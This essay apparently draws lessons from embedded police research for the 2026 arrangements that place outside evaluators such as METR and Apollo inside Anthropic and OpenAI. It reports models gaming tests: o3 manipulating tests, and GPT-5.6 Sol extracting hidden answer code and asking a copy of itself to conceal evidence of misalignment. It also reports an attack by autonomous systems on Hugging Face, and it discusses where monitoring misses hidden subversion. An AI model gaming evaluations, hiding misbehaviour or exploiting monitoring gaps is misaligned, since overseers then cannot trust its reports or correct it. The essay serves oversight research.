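# Independence of AI evaluators when companies control access and publication: lessons from embedded police research

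## Research from inside police forces and AI companies

Embedded researchers study an organisation from inside it, with a desk, a login or a place in meetings that outsiders do not have. Criminologists have worked this way in police forces for about two decades, and looser arrangements between academics and the police go back much further. In October and November 2026, two leading AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, announced that outside safety evaluators would work inside them. The host, meaning the police force or company that lets the researcher in, decides who enters and usually has some say over what the researcher sees and publishes. Readers of the resulting report have to ask how far the host shaped it, a question police researchers have long debated.

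### How researchers moved into police forces

August Vollmer, who ran the police in Berkeley, California, from 1905 to 1932, had university teachers instruct his officers in public administration, sociology and criminology. Over the following decades, the teaching turned into research. According to *Embedded Criminologists in Police Departments* (Braga, 2013), police executives began letting academics read department records, interview and survey officers, and ride along on patrol during the 1950s.

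These researchers were visitors to the police forces they studied. After American police faced a crisis of legitimacy in the late 1960s, researchers in the United States and Britain documented practices that conflicted with the law and some misconduct, as Hartmann, Hestehave and colleagues recount in *Knowing from Within* (2018). An applied tradition also emerged in the 1970s, which aimed to inform police policy and practice. The criminologists Burkhardt and Boivin describe research *on* the police, research *for* the police and, more recently, research *with* the police, in which the force and academics produce the study together.

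Research with the police spread slowly in the United States from the 1980s and 1990s, when forces took up community policing and began looking for all kinds of outside partners. Federal programmes later paid for some of this research. In a 2012 national survey cited by Braga, nearly a third of responding agencies reported taking part in a research partnership in the previous five years. Most of the work was still done as separate projects, in which academics collected data, analysed it, presented the results and left.

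Joan Petersilia, a professor at Stanford Law School, coined the term "embedded criminologist" in 2008 to describe roles like hers as special adviser for policy and research in California's corrections department. She held that post from 2004 to 2008, during Governor Schwarzenegger's attempt to reform the state's prisons. Braga applied the term to policing after becoming chief policy adviser to Boston's police commissioner in 2007. He had an office and a police email address, and the police budget covered half his salary. He describes the change as moving from external partner to internal resource.

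In practice there are many positions between the two, and Guerette, Lee-Silcox and Przeszlowski (2021), in *From Research Partner to Embedded Criminologist*, put forward a synthesised taxonomy of them. Two distinctions do most of the work in this literature. One is where the researcher sits. Burkhardt and Boivin list the academic who stays at a university and takes on a specific project, the civilian researcher whom the force hires (sometimes alongside a university post), and the "pracademic", a police officer with research training. The other is how closely the two sides work, for which they borrow a scale from Rojek and colleagues:

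- **Cooperation** is informal and short: some advice, or a dataset handed over.
- **Coordination** is a formal agreement around one project, and it ends with the project.
- **Collaboration** lasts across projects, and both sides produce the research.

The two distinctions do not always match, because a researcher can work at a university and still collaborate closely for years, as Braga did before taking the Boston post. Full embedding is also still fairly unusual. In Canada and Switzerland, the outside academic is still the most common type, although the Basel-Stadt police set up their own research unit in 2018 and Quebec's police academy has had a research centre since 2012.

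Police and academics both had reasons to work more closely together. The police had practical questions, which Braga summarises as what is going wrong and what to do about it, and their traditional methods had failed to bring down rising crime in the 1980s and 1990s. Officers complained that academic research was slow and detached from police work, and academics complained that officers wanted quick answers and ignored theory. When a study found that a programme had not worked, the academic regarded this as a result, but the officers who ran the programme could take it as a verdict on them. In Burkhardt and Boivin's experience, an outside researcher's report often reaches only the contact who commissioned it, whereas an inside researcher can raise a finding in a meeting or over coffee. Working more closely with the police also gave academics richer data, a better sense of how the force really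 worked and a chance to see their research used.

Burkhardt and Boivin point out, however, that police can do their main job without academics, while academics who study the police cannot do theirs without the police. A host that loses little by walking away has more bargaining power over the terms, and this is true of AI companies as well.

The police researcher Holmberg warned in 2014 and 2015 that Nordic police research was drifting towards work that police agencies define and control, and recommended more distance between researchers and the police. Hartmann and colleagues answered that only long, close study from inside the police yields knowledge rich enough to support real criticism. They may be right, but all four were current or former in-house researchers with the Danish police, and Braga wrote as the Boston commissioner's adviser. Their accounts are good evidence of what embedding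 makes possible, but weaker evidence that it leaves researchers' judgement intact, because people are poor at recognising their own bias.

### Who evaluates AI companies

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside an AI company that test its models or review its safety claims and practices. Some are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The best-known private ones are small and specialised. METR, a nonprofit, measures what AI systems can do on their own and assesses the resulting risks. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers to pursue a goal they did not intend. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studies model behaviour such as manipulation and builds open tools for that research.

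Until 2026, independent evaluators worked mostly from outside AI companies. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 these covered long autonomous tasks, deception, planning laboratory biology and offensive hacking. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies on safety, asked about o3, OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the firm Pattern Labs as testers. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes a typical test. In July 2026, Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with recent models and with earlier versions of GPT-5.6.

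Evaluators also review companies' arguments. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that section and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic's evidence included a survey about how people at the company used the model. METR objected to the size of the sample and the coarseness of the questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests. Useful outside reviewers do what METR did here, which was to judge the claim separately from the company's argument for it and publish both judgments.

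Both kinds of work depend on what the company hands over, and a finished model is only part of what matters. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that outsiders have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, while much of the risk depends on how developers use and govern those models internally. A company may run a model on its own systems for months before the public sees it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) bases its argument on a recent attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo holds that tests of a final version could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo stands to gain work from embedding, but the argument does not depend on trusting Apollo, since nobody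 can examine a training run by questioning the finished model.

### Embedding in 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March.

In September, after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the field, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of embedded evaluators (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Employee-like access means access to internal tools, documents and staff close to what the company's own risk team has. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge on 12 September,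 according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Others then tried to specify what the promise should mean. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They noted similar calls from Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella, and asked for editorial control, protection from retaliation and access equal to that of senior staff. Four days later OpenAI published its own list of four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), one principle was to give the company time to fix problems before publication.

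Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff began working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up any veto over their reports but kept a right to require some redactions.

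OpenAI's version followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four pilot partners. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful outputs. Transluce has six weeks to judge how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. The fourth partner, Goodfire, is a company that analyses the internal workings of models.

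Safety researchers immediately complained that this fell well short of Altman's pledge, as NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The critics are right that the access falls short, and the best evidence comes from Transluce, one of the partners, which states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, thought one could welcome the pilots and still call them a retreat from the pledge, which seems about right.

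### What independence means

An evaluator's independence is its control over five decisions: the question, the evidence examined, the analysis, the conclusion and what is published.

People often use "independence" to mean a lack of ties rather than control. Anthropic asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. The signatories of the Forum's letter rule out ownership by AI companies, other significant business with them and any payment that depends on the findings. Gyges adds personal ties and argues that METR fails this test, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Ties matter because they can give an evaluator reasons not to use the control it has. But an evaluator with no ties is still not very independent if the host picks every document it reads. Control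 is also easier for readers to check than ties, because the parties can write most of it into a contract and publish the terms.

Researchers can control one decision about a study without controlling the others. Hartmann and colleagues were employed by the Danish police and had negotiated terms that let them pursue their own research agendas, a freedom that many outside academics on police contracts lack. But their access to evidence was insecure. They describe being constantly moved between departments and having to bargain for data while a succession of superiors tried to work out what their role was.

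Transluce's position at OpenAI is nearly the reverse. It takes no payment from the company, can bring some of its own tools and tests, and has editorial control of its report, so it determines the conclusion and much of the analysis. Both sides agreed on the question. But OpenAI decides whether to grant any request for further evidence, and the contract limits what Transluce may publish. A reader told only that Transluce was unpaid, or only that OpenAI controlled access, would be misled.

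It also matters whether evaluators have the right to make a decision or need the host's permission. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review outright. Anthropic cut nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions, though it made minor changes to wording and method after feedback from Anthropic. But because publication depended on Anthropic's permission, outsiders cannot know what would have happened to a more damaging review.

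### How police forces and AI companies differ

The most basic difference between embedded criminologists and embedded AI evaluators is their job. An embedded criminologist is there to help the force improve, and Braga served as an adviser. Amodei's pledge gave embedded evaluators the job of verifying that a company keeps to its safety practices and reporting incidents, which is closer to inspection. But Goodfire looks much like an embedded criminologist, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Police evidence about researchers who grow attached to the programmes they helped to design should apply more readily to Goodfire than to METR.

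Criminologists also have far more potential hosts than AI evaluators do. The United States has roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies, so a criminologist refused by one can try others. This does not help someone who wants to study that particular force, but it keeps the field from depending on any single host. The four companies that participated in METR's study in early 2026 make up a large part of the AI frontier, so an evaluator whose relationship with one of them breaks down loses a good share of its subject. Police forces are also public bodies, and in the United States and many other countries, public-records laws let journalists and rival academics request the documents behind a study. Those laws do not cover a private company's internal files.

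Outsiders can measure some results of policing for themselves. Surveys of victims pick up crimes that never enter a police file. For a Swiss study of a police strategy, Burkhardt got residents' details from the registration office and asked the residents how safe they felt, so the force did not control that part of the data. Much about policing stays hidden without the force's help, especially how officers behave when nobody is watching, but a force that misreported its results would run some risk of being contradicted. Outsiders usually have nothing to compare with a company's account of an unreleased AI model, because the training records, the logs of internal use and often the model itself exist only inside the company. Even full access would not settle everything. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether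 an AI system might try to escape human control. An evaluator's report on that subject therefore relies heavily on judgement, and a reader who cannot see the evidence has little means of checking it.

Finally, some of the evidence is dangerous or valuable in itself. Police files hold names, addresses and details of live investigations, but a researcher can usually remove these and still report the finding, such as a burglary rate. Anthropic's reasons for secrecy are that some information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. In AI evaluations, the sensitive detail is often the finding itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic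 removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR added that some of the cuts were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to leave out.

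## Who is admitted, and who can end the arrangement

A researcher who wants to study a police force from the inside needs permission more than once. Senior officers approve or refuse the request, the force checks each person on the team, and the officers under study decide how far to cooperate. Later, someone decides whether the work may continue. Each of these decisions affects what the public learns, even if the force never changes the final report.

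### Getting into a police force

Hosts begin to shape research before anyone files a formal request. Burkhardt and Boivin recount that when Boivin's team wanted to study how COVID-19 curfews affected crime in Montreal, it first had to ask the police what data they could share. Asking first is a sensible way to plan a study, but researchers who do so may drop some questions early because they expect a refusal, and nobody records the dropped questions.

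The force then decides whether to take part. Burkhardt and Boivin write that a force afraid of the results will not spend time and money on a study. They also report that forces often stay out, or contribute little, because they lack money or staff. If forces decline because they expect bad results, the published studies will make policing look more effective than it is. The studies that go ahead can still be fairly typical when others decline for lack of staff, because those forces may have programmes much like everyone else's.

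The police then vet the researchers. The Montreal police had to clear every researcher before sharing any data, which took about six months, and the whole process took about a year. Forces have good reason to check who reads their files, but clearance also lets them reject a particular critic on security grounds that outsiders cannot examine. Delay alone can end a project with a year's funding, though the police are not always the cause. For a study of body-worn cameras, the police quickly found a practical way to share the footage, but access took another nine months because the university's ethics board worried about lawsuits.

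Senior approval does not oblige lower-ranking officers to cooperate, as Cram found in *Perceptions of me, conceptions of you* (2016). Over 12 months he spent 400 hours observing officers in southern England who monitored prolific offenders. Some officers "ducked and weaved" to avoid being watched, while others went out of their way to create encounters for him to observe. Cram, a young black man, considered whether race explained the avoidance. He doubted that it fully did, because groups of officers reacted very differently and he had no evidence that the welcoming ones held less problematic views about race. He concluded that officers who were at ease with their own role were more open to research. If he is right, an observer sees an unrepresentative set of officers even when the force has approved the research.

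Access can also end without anyone cancelling it, if a new police chief has no interest in the project. Burkhardt and Boivin note that trust attaches to people more than to institutions, so researchers often have to rebuild it when a new decision-maker arrives.

Much of this evidence comes from researchers describing their own experience. Cram's careful account is enough to show that officers can evade a researcher whom their superiors have approved, but not how common this is. Researchers who had an easy time have less reason to write about access, and those whom forces turned away at the start often have no study to publish. Researchers also cannot easily find out why they were kept out. Cram was there for a year and still had to choose between competing explanations. How much the evasion changed his findings is even harder to judge, since he did not see what the officers who avoided him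 did.

### How honest studies can give the wrong average

Refusals to admit evaluators can distort the evidence. Suppose 100 police forces run the same kind of programme to reduce crime, and it works in half of them and does nothing in the rest. The forces have a fair idea of whether their programme is working, and those where it is are much more willing to let evaluators in.

| Programme | Forces | Fall in crime | Share that admit evaluators | Forces evaluated |
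|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 50 | 10% | 80% | 40 |
| Does nothing | 50 | 0% | 20% | 10 |

Evaluators study 50 forces and measure every result correctly. Crime falls by 10% in 40 of those forces and does not fall in the other 10, so the average fall across the studies is 8%. The true average across all 100 forces is 5%. This gap exists even though no researcher has been dishonest and no force has altered a report. Better methods would not close it, because each study is already right about the force it covers.

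Getting more forces to take part would not necessarily help either. If 40% of successful forces and 10% of unsuccessful ones admitted evaluators, the evaluators would study only 25 forces, but the average would still be 8%. Doubling both rates would leave the error unchanged, because it depends on how many times more likely successful forces are to take part than unsuccessful ones.

A list of refusals would help more. Suppose a reader knew that 50 forces had refused, and that the programme's effect in any force lies between zero and 10%. The reader could then work out that the true average lies between 4% and 9%. This range is wide, but it contains the right answer, whereas a reader could not tell from the published average of 8% that the answer might be 5%.

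AI evaluators face a version of this problem. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to work with companies to assess whether the frontier AI industry "in aggregate" poses a significant near-term risk of humans losing control of AI. Its pilot in early 2026 covered the four companies that took part. If companies with weaker safety practices are more likely to stay out, the participants will look safer than the industry as a whole. The average is also the wrong measure for a catastrophic risk, since one careless developer could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Good results from the participants are therefore no reassurance about a company missing from the report.

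### How AI companies choose their evaluators

Anthropic selected its own evaluators. In October it named METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and said it was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. It also set out what it thinks evaluators need, beginning with expertise in testing frontier models. Expertise is a reasonable requirement, but a company that both writes and applies the criteria can pass over a qualified critic without explaining why.

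The terms that Transluce published also require OpenAI to review and approve the individual staff who will work inside it before the pilot starts. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company that lets outsiders use an unreleased model needs some check like this, as does a police force that admits researchers. But the company could stretch "confidentiality" to exclude someone who has criticised it in public. An evaluator might also avoid proposing such a person, in which case the company would never have to reject anyone.

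Transluce has promised to report which requests for further access OpenAI declines. The announced terms contain no similar promise about rejected staff. Evaluators could easily publish how many people the host rejected, without naming them.

Access to AI companies is also often short. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 for a preliminary assessment before the model's release. Short visits like this one and Transluce's six-week pilot suit an industry in which an evaluator who waited a year, as in Montreal, would be testing an obsolete model. But they also mean that the evaluator is soon asking for access again.

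### The hope of being invited back

An evaluator who wants to return has a reason to keep the host happy, even if the host never makes a threat. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 that has broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Transluce may have to write up the pilot while it negotiates the next assessment. That would be awkward for any evaluator, though it does not mean Transluce will go easy on OpenAI.

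Evaluators can soften a report without writing anything false. They might pick a narrower question, or read an ambiguous result in the company's favour and leave the less favourable reading to an appendix. They may do this without noticing. The company then receives a draft with nothing it would want to cut. So a report without redactions is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, including the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, from which Anthropic removed nothing.

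Disclosure rules have trouble with this incentive. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator who fears losing a job offer and future invitations if his report is anything short of glowing. He argues that no specific prompt in the checklist for AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, would catch the problem. A better checklist could at least require evaluators to disclose job offers. But disclosing a wish to be invited back would not help readers tell one report from another, because nearly every evaluator who depends on voluntary access has that wish.

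Reputation, however, gives evaluators a reason to be candid. Funders, governments and other researchers have little use for an evaluator they suspect of flattering its hosts. A company that wants the public to believe favorable findings about its models also needs an evaluator with a record of publishing unfavorable ones. This incentive works only if outsiders can eventually tell a soft report from an accurate one, which is difficult when the company holds most of the evidence.

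### Gyges's argument that METR cannot check Anthropic

Gyges made the bluntest case against voluntary access in an essay published on 16 September 2026, soon after Amodei promised to embed evaluators. Gyges mainly objects that METR has too many social and financial ties to Anthropic, but also argues that even a fully independent METR would be too small to keep a record of what Anthropic is doing, let alone restrain it. METR has about 35 employees, and Gyges thinks only a small fraction of them evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands.

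Gyges rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, because supervisors work for the government and a bank cannot opt out of supervision. METR's staff know that Anthropic can remove them if they don't "play nice". Anthropic could have given an auditor enforceable powers by contract, but did not. Gyges adds that societies mostly let industries regulate themselves where government control would threaten free speech, as with age ratings for films and video games. AI companies are poor candidates for the same treatment because they say their products could threaten national security or human survival.

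Gyges calls this objection the least of the four, but it is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic could still end the arrangement even if METR hired more people and cut its ties to the company.

The best reply starts by dropping the comparison with banks. METR had disowned that sort of role well before Amodei's pledge. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight, and it described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worried in September that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" went beyond what the science could support. Companies do not yet make standardised claims about safety that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. On this view, METR's job is to supply information, and its work should be judged against what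 the public would know without it.

METR's record also counts in its favour, because it suggests that METR does not put access above everything else. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's February risk report in May 2026, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access. In November, with its staff already working in Anthropic's offices, METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it was plausible that the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July.

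In both reviews, METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. The reviews show that METR can criticise Anthropic's reasoning and keep its access, but not what Anthropic would do if METR concluded that the risk was high.

A company that expelled a well-known evaluator after a critical report would suffer some harm, because the public would notice. Letting a fixed-term pilot expire would do the company much less harm, because outsiders would struggle to tell a punishment from a change of plan. Ongoing access, which Amodei promised, therefore protects an evaluator better than a series of short pilots, although neither gives the evaluator a right to stay.

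Gyges is right that METR has no power to restrain Anthropic, and right to object when the company's chief executive suggests otherwise. Gyges's essay is less convincing when it dismisses the arrangement as a fig leaf, because METR has told the public things about Anthropic's models and reasoning that the public could not have learned on its own, including some that were unwelcome to the company.

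### Testing models without an invitation

Evaluators can test some models without being admitted by the company. METR keeps a public list of its model evaluations and marks each one as a partnership or as having "no company involvement". Three of the 15 entries, all from 2025, had no company involvement. They cover DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and a group of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Alibaba's model family. DeepSeek and Alibaba have released the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of many of their models. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model, and the developer cannot take back a downloaded copy.

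The leading American companies mostly keep their models' weights private, so an uninvited tester has to use an ordinary account. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third-party AI research* points out that companies can restrict these accounts, and that many also block some requests that safety researchers would want to make. A company can therefore end uninvited access too, and that access covers only models the company has released.

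## What insiders are allowed to see

A researcher given access to a police force usually works with its records. These cover many encounters with the public, but only those that officers chose to begin. An officer who sees a driver and lets them pass does not file a report. A researcher can analyse every record correctly and still reach the wrong answer, because the people officers stop differ from those they let pass.

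### Police records and the people officers did not stop

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, worked out how large this error can be. Many studies of racial bias compare how often officers use force on the Black, Hispanic and white civilians they stop, adjusting for the circumstances of each stop. This comparison is fair if officers stop people of every race on the same grounds. But if officers stop only those white civilians who seem especially threatening, the white civilians in the records will be more dangerous on average, and officers will use force on them fairly often. The measured gap between the races then shrinks, and can vanish or reverse. More detailed data on each stop often cannot fix this, because the records include only people whom officers chose to stop.

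The correction relies on the fact that officers use force only on people they stop. If an officer stopped a man only because he was Black, any force used during the stop also happened because he was Black. Knox and colleagues therefore needed to know what share of the recorded stops of minority civilians would not have happened if the civilian had been white. That share cannot be calculated from police records, so the team drew on earlier research and settled on 32% for Black civilians and 35% for Hispanic civilians.

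An invented example shows how the correction works. Suppose the records contain 1,000 stops of Black civilians, 200 of which involved force, and officers used force in 18% of comparable stops of white civilians. Under the usual method, 18% of the 1,000 stops, or 180, would have involved force regardless of race, so race explains the other 20 of the 200 uses of force, or 10%. But if 320 of the stops would never have happened to a white civilian, only 680 comparable stops remain, and 18% of 680 is about 122. Race then explains about 78 of the 200 uses of force, or 39%.

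Knox and colleagues found a shift of the same size when they reanalysed New York City records from 2003 to 2013, extending a prominent 2019 article by the economist Roland Fryer. When they ignored bias in the decision to stop, they estimated that 10% of the uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians were discriminatory. After they corrected for that bias, the estimate was 39%. The estimated number of Black and Hispanic civilians handcuffed because of racial bias rose from 10,000 to about 56,000. For pushing Hispanic suspects against a wall, the estimate rose from 2.4 to at least 22 cases per 1,000 encounters. The *Erratum* (2020) corrected the latter figure from 26 to 22.

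The corrected numbers rest on assumptions that Knox and colleagues admit are sometimes hard to verify. In the invented example, the correction holds only if officers never stop white people for being white, and if the recorded white stops are a fair guide to how officers would have treated white civilians in the other 680. The result also depends on the assumed share of discriminatory stops, and raising that share from 32% to 35% increases the answer from 39% to about 42%. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026), in *Corrigendum*, reported that a coding error had made them use 35% for Black civilians too, though fixing it changed their estimates only slightly. The direction of the correction is more certain than its exact size. The usual method is not the cautious choice, because it implicitly sets the share of discriminatory stops at zero.

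Even the corrected estimate covers only what happens after an officer sees someone. If commanders send more officers into Black neighbourhoods, more Black residents will meet the police, and Knox and colleagues warn that their method leaves this out. Even a researcher with perfect access to stop records would need another source to study it, such as patrol orders.

AI companies' records of misbehaviour can have a similar gap. The material that OpenAI promised Apollo Research for its pilot includes "flagged behaviors", meaning cases that OpenAI's monitoring caught. One claim Apollo wants to test is that models have never tried to subvert their developers' control during internal use. A single flagged case could disprove this claim, but the records could not confirm it, because they would omit any attempt that evaded the monitoring.

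Apollo would learn more from a random sample of ordinary sessions, because flagged cases alone can't put an upper limit on the rate of attempted subversion. If an evaluator who could be trusted to recognise such attempts read 3,000 sessions picked at random and found none, the true rate would very probably be below one in 1,000. This is a weak guarantee, since a company with a million sessions could still have almost 1,000 attempts.

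### What testers can learn from queries

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate access into how far evaluators can get into the model, what the company tells them about it and how long they have. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access without spelling out what that means, so they propose three levels:

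| Level | What evaluators get | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries and outputs, minimal information | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Some of the model's internal signals, substantial information | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full access to the model's internals, including the ability to retrain it, and comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation |

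Testers who can only send queries can prove that a model can do something dangerous by getting it to do it, but they have much more trouble proving that it can't. A model that fails a test may lack the ability, but it may also have refused, a filter may have blocked the answer, or the testers may have used poor prompts. Charnock and colleagues use the term "false negative" for a dangerous ability that testers miss, and their main argument for deeper access is that it would reduce these.

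Undisclosed filters make the problem worse. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor has pointed out that outside testers cannot interpret a model's failures if they do not know when a filter is acting. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, for example, had hidden safeguards that limited its help with developing frontier language models. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make these safeguards visible, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

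Even visible filters interfere with measurement. In *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the education company DeepLearning.AI reported a test on which Fable 5 passed 22% of tasks, just behind GPT-5.5 at 24%, and argued that the safeguards had made it impossible to measure the model's abilities directly. It added that removing them would not fully solve the problem, because the public cannot use the unfiltered version. That objection holds for customers who want to know what they are paying for. But evaluators need the unfiltered score to assess what a model might do inside the company, where the filters may be off. To assess the risk of public misuse, they need both the filtered and unfiltered scores, since the difference shows how much of the protection comes from the filters.

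### From o3 to GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's tests of two OpenAI models, 14 months apart, show how access has grown. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that for o3, in April 2025, it gave outside testers early versions as well as the candidates for release. But METR complained of having little time, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more effort to draw out o3's abilities would have produced higher scores, so its results were closer to a minimum than a measurement of what the model could do. It also found o3 manipulating tests in its own favour. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

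For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided both the final model and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, along with the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Charnock and colleagues explain that this text can help testers distinguish a refusal or apparent failure from a real limit of ability. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about its safety claims and shared incidents from its own use of the model.

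Despite all this, METR could not put a firm number on the model's ability. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes about half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such attempts:

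- If METR counted cheating as failure, the time horizon was about 11 hours.
- If it threw out the tasks where the model cheated, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If it counted cheating as success, the estimate rose above 270 hours, further than METR's tasks can reliably measure.

METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The extra access therefore helped METR reach a conclusion partly by letting it use the company's own evidence. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve the post in which the conclusion appeared.

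METR found the model's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. The model had cheated fairly openly and had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, and OpenAI's monitoring had picked up such incidents. METR reasoned that monitoring able to catch these would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. This seems too generous, since OpenAI could share only the incidents it had noticed, and these don't show that its monitoring would catch misbehaviour that was better hidden. METR raised a similar concern when it warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might only have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that testing a model before release cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

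### Why Apollo wants to see training

Apollo Research uses a similar argument to call for employee-level access. It objects that tests of a finished model come too late, and this applies to more than the Hugging Face attack. During internal use, a misaligned model could also run copies of itself without permission or tamper with its successor's training. Apollo adds that models increasingly recognise tests, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

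In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the organisation lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence. Each needs different evidence:

- **Training did not reward subversion.** An evaluator has to see what the company rewarded during training, because the finished model does not come with a record of this.
- **Strong tests find no tendency towards subversion.** An evaluator needs the model itself, and preferably earlier versions, to see whether the behaviour appeared and later went out of sight.
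- **No model attempted subversion during internal use.** This takes logs of internal use, including sessions that no monitor flagged.
- **Monitors would notice a model reasoning about subversion.** To test this, an evaluator needs the raw reasoning text and the monitors that read it.

Querying a finished model provides evidence mostly about the second claim, so Apollo's case for wider access is convincing, at least for anyone who wants an outside judgement on the other three. Apollo is asking for more than an early copy of a model, because a tester can examine one without learning anything about how the company trained it.

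Internal documents can also reveal a company's doubts about its own case. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic handed over the full report and a draft critique by one of its own teams. METR could also send the company written questions and interview key employees. Outsiders often do not know what to ask for, and staff "help you find your blind spots", Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR.

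More access does not always bring a clear answer. In METR's autumn 2026 study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR wrote that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to interpret it. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reported.

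### What the 2026 agreements allow

Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. OpenAI's pilots are more limited, and each addresses a particular question. The table draws on the announcements by the companies and evaluators, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and on OpenAI's descriptions as Mowshowitz quotes them.

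| Evaluator and host | Team and duration | Models | Records and documents | Who decides on more access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; Anthropic pledged ongoing access | Internal AI tools | Employee-like access, close to that of Anthropic's risk team | Anthropic |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints | Relevant training data, test results, records of changes to training, flagged behaviour | OpenAI; the two sides disagree about the scope |
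| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned, the first on a single training run | Checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The model's recorded attempts at tasks in training and testing, monitoring records | OpenAI; METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
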